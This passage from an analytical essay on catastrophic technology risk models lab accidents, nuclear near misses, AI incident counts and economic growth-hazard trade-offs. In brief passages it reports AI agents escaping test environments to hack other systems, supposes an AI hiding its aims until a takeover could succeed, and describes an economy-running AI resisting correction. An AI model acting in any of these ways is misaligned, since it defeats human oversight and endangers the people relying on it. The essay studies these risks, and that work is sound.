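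Laboratory records are much less reliable. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) found published reports of 309 infections, eight deaths and 16 escapes. A follow-up, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), counted 712 infections between 2000 and 2024. The second review drew on 250 reports instead of 94, and three extra years can't plausibly explain the higher count. A 1951 survey of about 5,000 American laboratories found 1,342 infections and 39 deaths, more than either worldwide review, probably because the researchers asked the laboratories directly.

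Better reporting of laboratory accidents would help, but Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* notes that few countries require it. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* says that every existing list of such events is incomplete, partly because old ones keep coming to light.

Canada is one of the exceptions, because its licensed laboratories must report every exposure to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) found 67.5 exposure incidents per 1,000 licences in 2024, compared with an average of 55.5 from 2016 to 2023. The difference could be due to chance. *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada* (Tran, Abalos and colleagues, 2026) found that 96.6% of the 1,058 people affected since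 2016 did not develop an infection. Canada's exposure rate has therefore grown slowly, if at all, while the tools of biology became much cheaper. But it covers only accidents in licensed laboratories, and the models apply at least as much to people working outside them.

The record for nuclear weapons consists mostly of near misses. *Too Close for Comfort*, by Patricia Lewis, Heather Williams and colleagues (2014), describes 13 occasions between 1962 and 2002 when nuclear weapons were nearly used. Four fell in October and November 1962, around the Cuban missile crisis, and four between 1979 and 1983. The global number of warheads peaked later, at about 70,000 in 1986, and is now about 12,000. Near misses therefore followed political crises and technical faults more closely than the size of the arsenals. Governments can keep such events secret for decades, so a lack of known cases since 2002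 is weak evidence that the danger has passed.

A count of close calls also doesn't measure the risk of war. If each of the 13 had a 1% chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of at least one war was 12%. If each had a 10% chance, it was 75%.

### What do AI incident counts measure?

The record for AI is short. The AI Incident Database, a public collection based mainly on news reports, gained 149 incidents in 2023 and 233 in 2024, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*. At that pace, the yearly number would double every 19 months. But AI use grew faster. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's weekly users rose from about 100 million in late 2023 to about 300 million in late 2024. Incidents per user may therefore have fallen by about half, though the comparison is crude because many incidents involve other systems.

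Reliance on the news distorts the count in both directions. As AI became a popular subject, journalists began to cover harms they would once have ignored, but they also lose interest in a type of harm once it becomes common. Many private harms never reach the news. The database also counts an embarrassing chatbot reply and a death as one incident each. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a similar monitor that collects news reports automatically, so it has much the same biases.

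In 2025, the first year the FBI counted scams involving AI, it received 22,364 complaints about them, with losses of almost $893 million, according to Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026). That is about 4% of all reported losses. The true share could be higher, because victims often can't tell whether a scammer used AI. One year of data also can't show whether these losses are rising.

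Some of the most relevant events become public only if companies choose to disclose them. In 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems, as Reuters reported in December. These cases are evidence of what agents can do, but nobody can calculate a rate from them without knowing how many similar events went unnoticed or undisclosed.

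### Why small harms may not predict large ones

Accident counts are a poor guide to total damage when a few events cause most of it. In 2025 the airline accident rate fell from 1.42 to 1.32 per million flights, but deaths on board rose from 244 to 394. IATA attributes more than 77% of those deaths to two crashes. The deadlier one, Air India 171, killed 241 people on board. Airbus and Boeing leave it out of their statistics because investigators haven't yet established the cause. Including it would raise Boeing's 2025 total from 67 deaths on board to 308.

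Damage from cyberattacks is similarly uneven. The White House estimated that NotPetya, malware that the Russian military released in 2017, did about $10 billion of damage worldwide. That is about seven times the total cybercrime losses that victims reported to the FBI that year.

Statisticians call losses of this kind heavy-tailed, meaning that very large events are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Suppose that events ten times as damaging are only a third as likely. Each tenfold increase in size then adds over three times as much expected damage as the one before. Most of the expected damage comes from events that are unlikely to appear in a short record, so the average recorded loss will usually be lower than the true expected loss.

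Blacksell and colleagues counted eight deaths from laboratory infections in two decades. If COVID-19 began with a laboratory accident, which remains disputed, the total would be more than seven million.

Some catastrophes may have no smaller version. An AI system that aimed to take control might behave well until it was likely to succeed, so there would be few failed attempts to count. Pandemics do have smaller versions, since disease outbreaks vary widely in size.

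A large catastrophe could happen before any smaller one. Shovelain and Turchin cite an estimate by the writer Willard Wells that smaller catastrophes are two to three times as likely as larger ones. If the two kinds occur independently and that ratio stays constant, the first catastrophe would be a large one a quarter to a third of the time.

### What does a quiet past prove?

No technology has caused civilisation to collapse in the roughly 80 years since the first nuclear weapons. If the hazard rate, h, had been constant throughout, the chance of 80 years without a collapse would be e^(−80h). This chance falls to 5% when 80h is about 3, so h is about 3.7% a year. Statisticians call this value of h the 95% upper bound. The hazard could have been higher, but the chance of avoiding collapse for 80 years would then have been less than 1 in 20.

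The bound is much weaker if the hazard has been rising, because survival limits only the cumulative hazard, to about 3, and most of that could have built up recently. The table gives the highest present hazard that passes the same test under different growth rates.

| Hazard over the past 80 years | Highest hazard rate now | Chance of catastrophe in the next ten years at that rate of growth |
|---|---|---|
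| Constant | 0.037 a year | 31% |
| Doubling every 20 years | 0.11 a year | 73% |
| Doubling every 10 years | 0.21 a year | 95% |
| Doubling every 2 years | 1.04 a year | over 99.9% |

When the hazard doubles at regular intervals, each doubling period adds about as much cumulative hazard as all the time before it. A world at the limit in the last row would therefore have a 95% chance of catastrophe within the next two years, even after 80 years without one.

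These figures are upper limits, so a present hazard far below them fits the record just as well. But a much lower hazard would not necessarily make the future safe. If the cumulative hazard so far were 0.03, the chance of surviving until now would have been 97%, but if it doubled every two years, it would still reach 3 in about 13 years. Survival so far therefore rules out only steep curves on which the dangerous period should already have arrived.

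### Does it matter that only survivors can ask?

The record may be an even weaker guide to the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to record an event that killed everyone. Every observer must find a past without such an event, however dangerous the world is. In "Anthropic Shadow" (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom give this gap in the record its name and argue that anyone who estimates the risk directly from the past will tend to set it too low. In the extreme case, a past without extinction would carry no information about the hazard.

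The main reply is that any observers will see a past without extinction, but a more dangerous world is less likely to have observers at all. Suppose the annual risk of extinction was equally likely to be 0.1% or 4%. The chance of surviving 80 years is 92% in the safer world and 4% in the more dangerous one. By ordinary Bayesian reasoning, survival then lowers the probability of the dangerous world from 50% to about 4%. If survival carried no information, that probability would stay at 50%.

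The philosopher John Leslie imagines a prisoner facing a firing squad of expert marksmen who all miss. The prisoner couldn't have observed any other outcome, but would still have good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. People who were already alive in 1945 are in much the same position.

The reply is persuasive for those people, but philosophers still disagree about whether somebody born later should treat their own existence as evidence in the same way. This disagreement matters less in practice than it might seem, because the anthropic argument applies with full force only to catastrophes that leave no observers. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave billions of witnesses, so its absence is ordinary evidence. Even if survival counts fully as evidence, it gives only the weak limits in the table above.

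### Which patterns would count for or against the steep models?

Rising totals alone are weak evidence of a growing hazard, because they may reflect wider use or better reporting. The clearest evidence would be a rise in serious harm per user, per laboratory or per attempted attack, under unchanged reporting rules. The case would be stronger if the time between serious events kept shrinking in several fields at once, or if untrained people began to cause harm that had previously required experts. A rise that continued despite much heavier spending on defence would also be hard to explain unless the hazard were growing.

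If serious harm stayed level while capability grew many times over, that would count against the models, especially if attackers with full access to the new tools kept failing. The fall in household virus infections is modest evidence of this kind. It undermines the malware analogy, since defences kept most of a rapidly growing threat from doing damage, but it doesn't refute a model of global catastrophe. A lack of small disasters would be much weaker evidence against a sudden AI takeover, which might happen without any beforehand.

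Even a steep rise would be hard to recognise at first. Suppose serious events now occur once a decade on average. If their rate stays constant, there is a 67% chance of seeing none in the next four years. If the rate doubles every two years, that chance is still 42%. Over ten years the difference becomes obvious, with about nine events expected instead of one, but by then the rate would be 32 times its starting level.

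## Must risk rise as technology advances?

Risk does not have to rise, even if technology never stops improving. Economists who model the two together often start from similar growth paths but reach opposite conclusions, because they make different assumptions about how the hazard rate depends on capability and how people respond to danger.

### A gentler link between growth and hazard

In Shovelain and Turchin's simplest growing model, the hazard rate grows exponentially. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider a much gentler link. They imagine an economy that AI has taken over, in which nobody acts to reduce the danger as output grows. In one version, the hazard rate follows the logarithm of consumption:

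hazard rate = ε × log(consumption)

Here ε sets the strength of the link, and consumption is measured as a multiple of the subsistence level. If consumption grows exponentially, its logarithm rises by the same amount every year, so the hazard rate rises linearly and the cumulative hazard grows with the square of time.

Suppose consumption starts at subsistence and grows at a continuous rate of 30% a year, doubling every 2.3 years. If the hazard rate were proportional to consumption, the cumulative probability of extinction could rise from 10% to 90% in about ten years. If the hazard rate is instead proportional to the logarithm of consumption, with ε at 0.001, the same rise takes 97 years. Humanity's expected survival time is then inversely proportional to the square root of the growth rate, so it falls from about 230 years at 3% growth to 72 years at 30%.

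Even with the logarithm, double-exponential growth would bring back the dangerous decade, because the logarithm of a double exponential is roughly an ordinary exponential. Hyperbolic growth is less dangerous. If consumption starts at subsistence and becomes infinite in year 20, the hazard rate also becomes infinite, but the cumulative hazard up to that date is only 20ε, or 0.02 in this example.

In another version, the hazard rate rises with consumption towards a ceiling. With a ceiling of 1% a year, the cumulative probability of extinction takes at least 220 years to go from 10% to 90%. Extinction is still certain eventually in both versions, because the hazard rate never falls. Growiec and Prettner chose these formulas for being more cautious than earlier ones, and had no data that would favour either. The formulas still show that danger need not grow exponentially when technology does.

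### State risk and transition risk

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) distinguish two kinds of risk from technology. State risk comes from technology a society already has, such as stockpiles of nuclear weapons, so people face it every year they stay at that level of technology. Transition risk comes from developing something new, so people face it once for each invention. Gan's state and step hazards for AI follow the same distinction.

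Under state risk, what matters is how long a society stays at each level of technology. A small gain in capability, dA, takes a time equal to dA divided by the speed of progress, and during that time people face the hazard rate that goes with that level. Adding up all the levels gives:

total state risk = ∫ (hazard rate at A ÷ speed of progress at A) dA

Faster progress through any range of A lowers the total risk if nothing else changes. Stopping is the worst choice, because the hazard rate then stays above zero forever and a catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to its 1924 condition. The hazard may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again. If this were repeated enough times, one of the standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

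This argument has a surprising consequence for super-exponential growth. Suppose the hazard rate is A^m and technology follows dA/dt = A^r, where r is the returns exponent. Then:

total state risk = ∫ A^m/A^r dA = ∫ A^(m−r) dA

The integral runs from today's capability to infinity. It is finite only if the power m − r is below −1, or r > m + 1. In that case people have some chance of surviving as capability rises to infinity, even though the hazard rate also becomes infinite. Trammell and Aschenbrenner don't work out this case, but it follows from their integral.

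If h is today's hazard rate and g is today's growth rate, the total comes to:

total state risk = (h/g) × 1/(r − m − 1)

The table gives the probability of catastrophe if the hazard rate is now 1% a year and technology is now growing at a rate that would double it in two years.

| How the hazard rate depends on capability | r = 1.1 | r = 1.6 | r = 2 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (m = 0) | 25% | 4.7% | 2.8% | 1.4% |
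| Square root (m = 0.5) | certain | 25% | 5.6% | 1.9% |
| Proportional (m = 1) | certain | certain | certain | 2.8% |
| Square (m = 2) | certain | certain | certain | certain |

The same rule explains why a hazard rate of 0.01/√(1 − t/20) leaves a good chance of reaching year 20, while 0.01/(1 − t/20) leaves no chance. Both have r = 2, but m is 0.5 in the first and 1 in the second.

The escape is much less comforting in practice, because it requires growth that never stops. If m is 0.5 and r is 2, but capability reaches a ceiling at a million times today's level, the hazard rate would rise to a thousand times today's, or 10 a year, and stay there. The chance of surviving one more year would then be about 1 in 22,000. Moving quickly through dangerous levels of technology helps only if a safer level lies beyond them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's conclusion depends on this condition. They find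 that acceleration brings safety closer if the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero fast enough. Otherwise, slowing down can't prevent a catastrophe in the long run.

### When the danger lies in the inventing

Speed gives no such advantage under the simplest kind of transition risk. If each of 20 inventions has a 1% chance of ending civilisation, the total risk is 18% whether people make them over 20 years or in a single year. Doubling the pace doubles the hazard rate but halves the time it lasts, so r does not affect the total risk. Stopping after ten inventions does reduce the total risk, to 9.6%.

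In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) uses a model of this kind to ask how long a society should keep using advanced AI. In the main example, each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of human extinction. Every doubling of consumption therefore adds about 0.07 to the cumulative hazard, however quickly it happens. Jones finds that people should stop using the AI when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the hazard rate. That ratio is 10 in this example, and the value of a year of life in the United States today is about 6.

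The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Suppose the hazard is 1% a year. If each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last, the value of life rises so slowly that people should continue for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one in three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster, with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and would have accepted a 4% risk. If the hazard is 2% a year, they should not start at all in either case.

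Growiec and Prettner ask a similar question, assuming a coefficient of 1.5, growth of 30% a year after an AI takeover, and a 3% discount rate. Their imaginary planner accepts a one-off risk of extinction only if it is below 0.28%. If the hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption, the planner never accepts AI of this kind. Jones notes, however, that people might reasonably accept larger risks if AI also greatly reduced deaths from disease. These results show which risks might be worth taking, not how large the risks are. But a society that followed such advice would stop long before the steep part of Shovelain and Turchin's curve.

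Inventing things faster may also be more dangerous, if people have less time to learn from each invention before starting the next. In that case, there is a safest speed. For example, suppose each doubling of technology adds 0.001 to the cumulative hazard for every year it takes, plus 0.1 divided by the number of years. A doubling that takes ten years adds 0.02, but one that takes one year or 100 years adds 0.101. In a revised version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and could easily be high. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), this rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

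People disagree about whether more of today's risk comes from existing technology or from inventing new technology. In a forum discussion of an earlier draft by Aschenbrenner, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter argued that the hazard would fall close to zero if growth stopped, because nobody would be inventing new dangers. Ord had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from human causes at about 19% over the next century, and removing the dangers that depend on future technology left between 0.3% and 4%. Someone replied that most of Ord's 19% comes from later in the century. If today's hazard is 1% a century, and most of it comes from existing weapons and an unstable climate, stopping growth might lower it only to 0.8%.

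On either set of figures, a halt would make the coming century much safer than Ord expects. But at a risk of 0.8% a century, the cumulative probability of catastrophe would still pass 50% after about 8,700 years. People who accept the same figures could therefore disagree about a halt, with those who care mainly about the next few generations favouring it and those concerned with the very distant future opposing it.

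### Buying safety

Richer societies can also spend more on protection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add this to their model by letting people give up some consumption to reduce the hazard:

hazard rate = constant × A^α × x^β

Here A is the most that society could consume and x is the share of it that people actually consume. In the paper's illustration α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling technology doubles the hazard rate if x stays the same. But if people keep their old level of consumption and spend the entire gain on safety, x halves. That alone would cut the hazard rate to a quarter, so together with the doubling from technology, the rate falls by half.

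Poor societies have little reason to give up consumption for safety, because extra consumption is worth a lot to them. As people get richer, more consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they spend a growing share on safety. The hazard rate first rises and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist Simon Kuznets, who thought inequality rose and then fell as countries developed.

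In their simulation, technology grows by 2% a year. The hazard rate is now about 0.1% a year and peaks in about 25 years, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is 65%. A sudden leap of ten years' progress would raise that chance by 0.7 percentage points. They chose some of the numbers to put the peak at roughly that date, so the simulation isn't a forecast.

Survival in this model requires that extra consumption lose its value fast enough, with a coefficient above 1, and that technology keep growing quickly. With the simulation's other settings unchanged, a catastrophe would be certain if technology grew in proportion to the fifth power of time or more slowly, because people would not become rich enough soon enough.

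There is some evidence that richer societies spend more on safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) points to the rising share of spending that goes to health and the sharp increase in research on alternative energy. But people who pay for health care get most of the benefit themselves, whereas protection against extinction benefits everyone, including those who pay nothing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the world spent only about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, although they think this leaves out a lot of relevant spending, such as the cost of regulation.

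### When safety cannot keep pace

The case for acceleration fails if safety measures improve at a rate that doesn't depend on technology. In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the hazard rate is proportional to technology but falls with the square of time as safety measures improve. If technology grows with the square root of time, the hazard rate falls as 1/t^1.5, so the total risk over all time is finite and catastrophe may never happen. If technology grows faster, as t^1.5, the hazard rate falls only as 1/√t. Each year is still safer than the last, but the hazard rate falls so slowly that the total risk is infinite and catastrophe is eventually certain.

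Safety research on AI could fall behind in this way. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) explains that slower development prolongs exposure to state risk but also gives safety research more time. In Gan's baseline, the cumulative hazard is 1.39, and half of it comes from state risk. If developers took twice as long to pass each level and learned nothing in the extra time, that half would double and the chance of catastrophe would rise from 75% to 87.5%. If they went twice as fast without losing any safety knowledge, the chance would fall to 65%. Taking twice as long therefore lowers the chance of catastrophe only if the extra research cuts the hazard by more than a third on average.

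This would be feasible if safety research were as productive as Gan assumes, but it would be slow. Gan calculates that researchers would have to reduce the final system's hazard 57-fold to keep it below a limit of about 1% a month. Even with every chip devoted to safety, that would take at least 17 months, almost as long as the 18 months that full-speed development takes. A less drastic policy would move some computing power from customers to safety research early on, without delaying new systems. It would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, but customers would receive 11.5% less service over those 18 months.

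Rivalry could also prevent societies from buying safety as they get richer. A criticism credited to Carl Shulman in the discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* is that countries spend on war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered. That fear doesn't go away when people have plenty to consume. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, similarly find that the danger from advanced AI depends on market structure and institutions as well as on the technology. Aschenbrenner accepted, in a reply to another commenter, that society may be far from the best level of safety spending. The optimistic models have a serious weakness here because they assume that a single planner decides for everyone.

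Growiec and Prettner describe another way the response could fail. An AI system running the economy might have fixed its goals before anyone realised that growth was dangerous, and might then resist correction. In that case, safety spending would stay at zero however rich the world became, and risk would never reach the falling half of the Kuznets curve.

### One terrible invention or many weak points

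In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn might contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make from common materials. Individuals could then have destroyed cities, and no government could have monitored everyone.

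Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments can't reliably prevent individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, states can't reliably solve global problems together, and people have a wide range of motives, including destructive ones. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a halving of world output that lasts for more than ten years.

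Drawing a ball is a transition risk, since the danger depends on how many balls people draw, not how fast they draw them. But nobody can put a black ball back, so if the technology doesn't destroy civilisation immediately, it creates a state risk that lasts until people find a defence or a way to control it. Besides lone attackers, Bostrom considers technologies that could give states a strong reason to strike first, or give millions of people an incentive to take actions that each do a little harm, as in a much worse version of global warming.

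David Manheim argues in "The Fragile World Hypothesis" (2020) that civilisation could become vulnerable without ever drawing a black ball. As technology advances, systems become more complex and interdependent, and competition removes the spare capacity that would help them cope with failures. Each change may be sensible by itself, but eventually an ordinary shock could spread from one system to the next and cause a collapse from which people could not recover. Manheim presents this as a possible kind of vulnerable world, so his hypothesis is compatible with the vulnerable world hypothesis.

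A fragile world needs different remedies. Banning one dangerous invention, or watching for people who want to use it, does little if the danger lies in the connections between useful systems. Backups, local stocks and the ability to operate by hand would help more, but they cost money that competitors can save by going without them. Growiec and Prettner give an extreme example in which people come to depend on AI for their survival and no longer understand the machines it built when it stops working.

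Neither hypothesis includes an estimate of the hazard rate. Bostrom's urn might contain no black balls, and surviving every draw so far is weak evidence about new kinds of technology. Wealth also counteracts fragility, since richer societies can afford better hospitals, stronger buildings and larger reserves. Still, Manheim's argument shows that counting dangerous technologies or capable actors could miss an important part of the risk.

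### Attack and defence

Whether a more capable world is more dangerous also depends on who gains more from new capabilities, attackers or defenders. "How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?" (2019), by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, examines what happens when both sides increase their investment together. In simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, growing investment helps attackers at first and defenders later.

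If attackers and defenders both become more capable, the hazard could first rise and then fall, even if their motives and concern for safety stay the same. Suppose, for example, that a program has 20 security flaws, that attackers and defenders each have the same chance p of finding any one of them, and that an attack succeeds if attackers find a flaw that defenders have missed. When p is 1%, attackers have an 18% chance of success. When p is 50%, they almost always succeed. When p is 99%, their chance is back to 18%, and at 99.9% it is only 2%, because defenders have found and fixed nearly every flaw.

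Some evidence from 2026 suggests that AI is moving defenders along this curve. Mozilla worked with Anthropic to search for flaws in its Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 in two weeks, and Firefox's April release fixed 271 that the more capable Claude Mythos Preview had found. This is a large gain for a well-staffed project that can repair its own code and update its users' browsers automatically. These counts don't show how many flaws remain, which determines whether defenders are near the safe end of the curve.

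Flaws also have to be patched once they are found. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it said that more than 99% of the flaws the model had found in other software had not yet been patched. Hospitals, factories and small firms often run old systems that nobody updates, and programmers keep adding new code with new flaws. Early access helps defenders, but the head start is short because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones in hacking. Even if the favourable end of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve exists, some defenders may not reach it in time.

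Defence may be harder still in biology, because human bodies can't be updated remotely as software can. Sotos gives several reasons why it could lag behind attack. Each new threat may need its own remedy. If there were a million possible attacks and each took a year to counter, civilisation could remain exposed for a million years. A remedy that works in the laboratory would also have to reach people before the disease had spread too far. Health authorities would need to detect the attack, identify its cause, and then develop, test, manufacture and distribute the remedy, perhaps in billions of doses. Governments would have to make the right decisions in time, and some attacks might have no remedy.

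Sotos calls these considerations speculative, and they apply mainly to remedies designed for one disease. Cleaner indoor air, protective equipment and wastewater monitoring can work against many diseases, including unknown ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that wastewater monitoring reduces the danger from biological experiments by the same proportion however many are under way. Broad defences like these, if they are in place before an attack, are the best answer to the claim that attackers will always be one step ahead.

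### Would a smaller catastrophe stop progress?

Shovelain and Turchin suggest that a smaller catastrophe might halt technological progress before a larger one becomes possible. For this to work, the smaller one has to come first and people have to respond by stopping. Suppose a large catastrophe would otherwise be certain, small ones are always k times as likely as large ones, and each small one ends the danger for good with probability q. The chance of a large catastrophe is then:

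1/(1 + kq)

Willard Wells estimates that k is between two and three. On that estimate, the chance of a large catastrophe is 40% to 50% if half of the small ones end the danger, and around 80% if one in ten does. Even if every small catastrophe ended the danger, the chance of a large one would be at least 25%.

History suggests that q is low for technologies that countries or companies compete over. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl slowed the construction of nuclear power stations in many countries, but they didn't end nuclear weapons programmes. An arms race followed the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. COVID-19 sped up the development of vaccines and the biotechnology behind them. Disasters often lead to better safety rules, as in aviation, which may be a more realistic benefit than a permanent halt.

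Even if a disaster permanently halted technological progress, state risk would remain, and the survivors might have weaker governments and less money for defence. The disaster could therefore slow the growth of the hazard rate while raising its level.

### Limiting the number of capable actors

Shovelain and Turchin's other main remedy is to restrict dangerous technology to fewer people, for instance through licences. With a two-year doubling time, a one-off removal of nine tenths of the capable actors would delay the curve by only 6.6 years, so governments would have to keep the number from growing again for as long as the technology remained dangerous.

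The most obvious drawback of restricting a technology is losing its benefits. Sotos imagines a future in which 200,000 hospitals employ a million people to write personalised genetic treatments, mainly for cancer. If each of them could end civilisation, keeping the risk of catastrophe to 1% over ten years would require each person to have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of causing it in any year. Licensing only a few hundred specialists would be much safer but would leave many patients without treatment. Jones's exception for life-saving AI applies here too, because the harms and benefits are both measured in lives.

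Enforcement has drawbacks of its own. To illustrate how a government might prevent attacks that use an easily made weapon, Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device that continuously records what they do. He acknowledges that despotic governments could abuse such a system. In "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that a lasting worldwide dictatorship would itself be a global catastrophe, and that measures against other dangers could make such a dictatorship more likely. Sotos doubts that anything short of perfect surveillance could eliminate the risk from individuals.

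Restricting a technology also gives more power to those who keep it. Growiec and Prettner warn that a few political leaders or heads of AI companies may decide whether to deploy the most dangerous systems, and that these people seem unusually willing to take risks. If the remaining actors each have a higher p than those excluded, the hazard rate falls proportionally less than the number of actors. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) that restricting AI to a few actors is hard to enforce and creates single points of failure. They would rather make society more resilient to misuse.

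These objections are weaker against controls on one step that an attacker can't avoid than against controls on a whole field. Closing off a single difficult step in Sandberg and Nelson's chain can exclude nearly all weak actors. For instance, companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers and the sequences they request without monitoring everyone who studies biology. This screening loses its value once people can make the same DNA themselves, so it gives defences time to improve but can't replace them.

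## How much can a fitted curve tell us about the date?

Safeguards that buy time are easier to plan if we know when the danger will arrive. A curve that fits past data well often predicts the next doubling or two, but it is a poor guide to when growth will slow down, stop or blow up. When a steep model is used to forecast a dangerous decade, the forecast depends on that timing.

### Three curves that start alike

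The standard S-curve is the logistic curve, which adds a damping term to exponential growth:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

When A is a hundredth of the ceiling K, the growth rate is still 99% of its initial value k, and at a tenth it is still 90%. It falls to half of k only at K/2, the inflection point, where the curve stops getting steeper.

In the table below, all three curves start at 1 and initially double in about a year. The S-curve has a ceiling of 100, and the hyperbola has a returns exponent of 1.1.

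| Year | S-curve | Exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 4 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 8 | 10 |
| 4 | 14 | 16 | 26 |
| 6 | 39 | 64 | 216 |
| 8 | 72 | 256 | 3,250 |
| 10 | 91 | 1,024 | 135,000 |

In year 4, the hyperbola is less than twice as high as the S-curve. METR's individual time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3, so one measurement with that much error would not be enough to distinguish the curves. By year 10, the curves differ by a factor of about 1,500.

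Doubling times are little help in telling an S-curve from a pure exponential. Going from 5% to 10% of the ceiling on the S-curve takes only 8% longer than a doubling on the exponential, and going from 10% to 20% takes 17% longer. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 changed by more than either of these differences when METR enlarged its set of tasks.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) examines this problem for S-curves in general. These curves often fit past data very well but tend to predict the future badly unless the data run from before the inflection point to after it, by which time growth has already begun to slow.

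More accurate data would not always solve the problem. A logistic curve has three unknown constants, so three perfect measurements would determine it. But as *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* points out, real damping need not be logistic. It might not begin until later, for a separate reason. For example, the first people to adopt a new product are enthusiasts, and we may learn nothing about the reluctant majority from their behaviour. Sometimes we can work out the ceiling from other facts, for example that a disease can't infect more people than there are, but the date of the slowdown may still be very uncertain.

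Telling an exponential from a hyperbola is just as hard. Ord calls blow-up a global property, so returns over a limited range cannot show whether it will happen. Suppose capability doubles every year until it is a thousand times today's level, and the returns exponent then rises to 1.1. Ten years of perfect data would show a constant doubling time, yet a singularity would follow about 14 years after the exponent rose. If the exponent instead starts at 1.1 and later falls to 1, doubling times shrink for years but no singularity comes. Ord suggests also looking at other evidence, such as whether returns are rising or falling and how much further the generation time could shrink.

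### Calling the bend too early

METR considered an S-curve for its time horizons but found the inflection point would be far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, which had already passed. On their measure of error, the S-curve fitted about 12 times better than METR's exponential.

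Much of that advantage comes from how Ge and colleagues measured error. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% miss counts equally at any length. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself, so a 10% miss on a 160-minute horizon counts as much as a 16-minute miss on a five-minute one. The few most recent models therefore largely determine the curve. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and offer the S-curve as a plausible alternative, not a rigorous forecast.

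They also give a reason to expect a slowdown. In their second model, capability is the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for the training that teaches it to reason step by step. They prove that when several S-curves start at different times and are multiplied together, the product can keep growing rapidly until the last one levels off. Steady growth could therefore come from a series of separate breakthroughs, and would end if the breakthroughs did. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the example of air speed records. Successive kinds of engine raised the record to about 3,500 km/h, and then nobody had enough reason to pay for the next one.

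The S-curve with the 2025 inflection point failed almost at once, because the next AI model released after the analysis landed above it. The two-part model failed soon after. Its projection stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then levelled off. A seven-month doubling from GPT-5's horizon in August 2025 gives about seven hours for July 2026, but the best models had already passed 16 hours, so both curves were too low before they separated. This doesn't rule out a later slowdown, and METR's original tasks are now too easy to detect one.

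Astral Codex Ten lists other forecasters who made the same mistake. The United Nations repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters repeatedly expected the growth of solar power to stall. For a trend that nobody understands, the essay recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. If AI's rapid progress began in 2019, the rule gives a 22% chance that it ends within two years. But the answer depends on when the trend began. If the relevant trend is the faster one that started in 2024, it was about two years old when the essay appeared, and the chance rises to 50%.

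### Does a limit make the technology safe?

Every exponential process in the real world eventually meets a limit. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a post on the EA Forum, argues from this that AI will level off roughly where human knowledge does. It cites limits on chips and training data and the slowness of experiments. It also argues that algorithms improve most at the start, as sorting methods did in the 1950s, and that even a vastly more intelligent system could not predict the weather or other chaotic events far ahead. It concludes that AI's upper limit is probably something like a very intelligent person who remembers everything humanity has learned.

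A ceiling on capability prevents a catastrophe only if it lies below the level at which the technology becomes dangerous. If the dangerous level is a tenth of the ceiling, a logistic curve reaches it only 0.15 doubling times later than an exponential does, or about two months later if capability doubles every year. The delay is one doubling time if the dangerous level is half the ceiling, and 3.3 doubling times if it is nine tenths.

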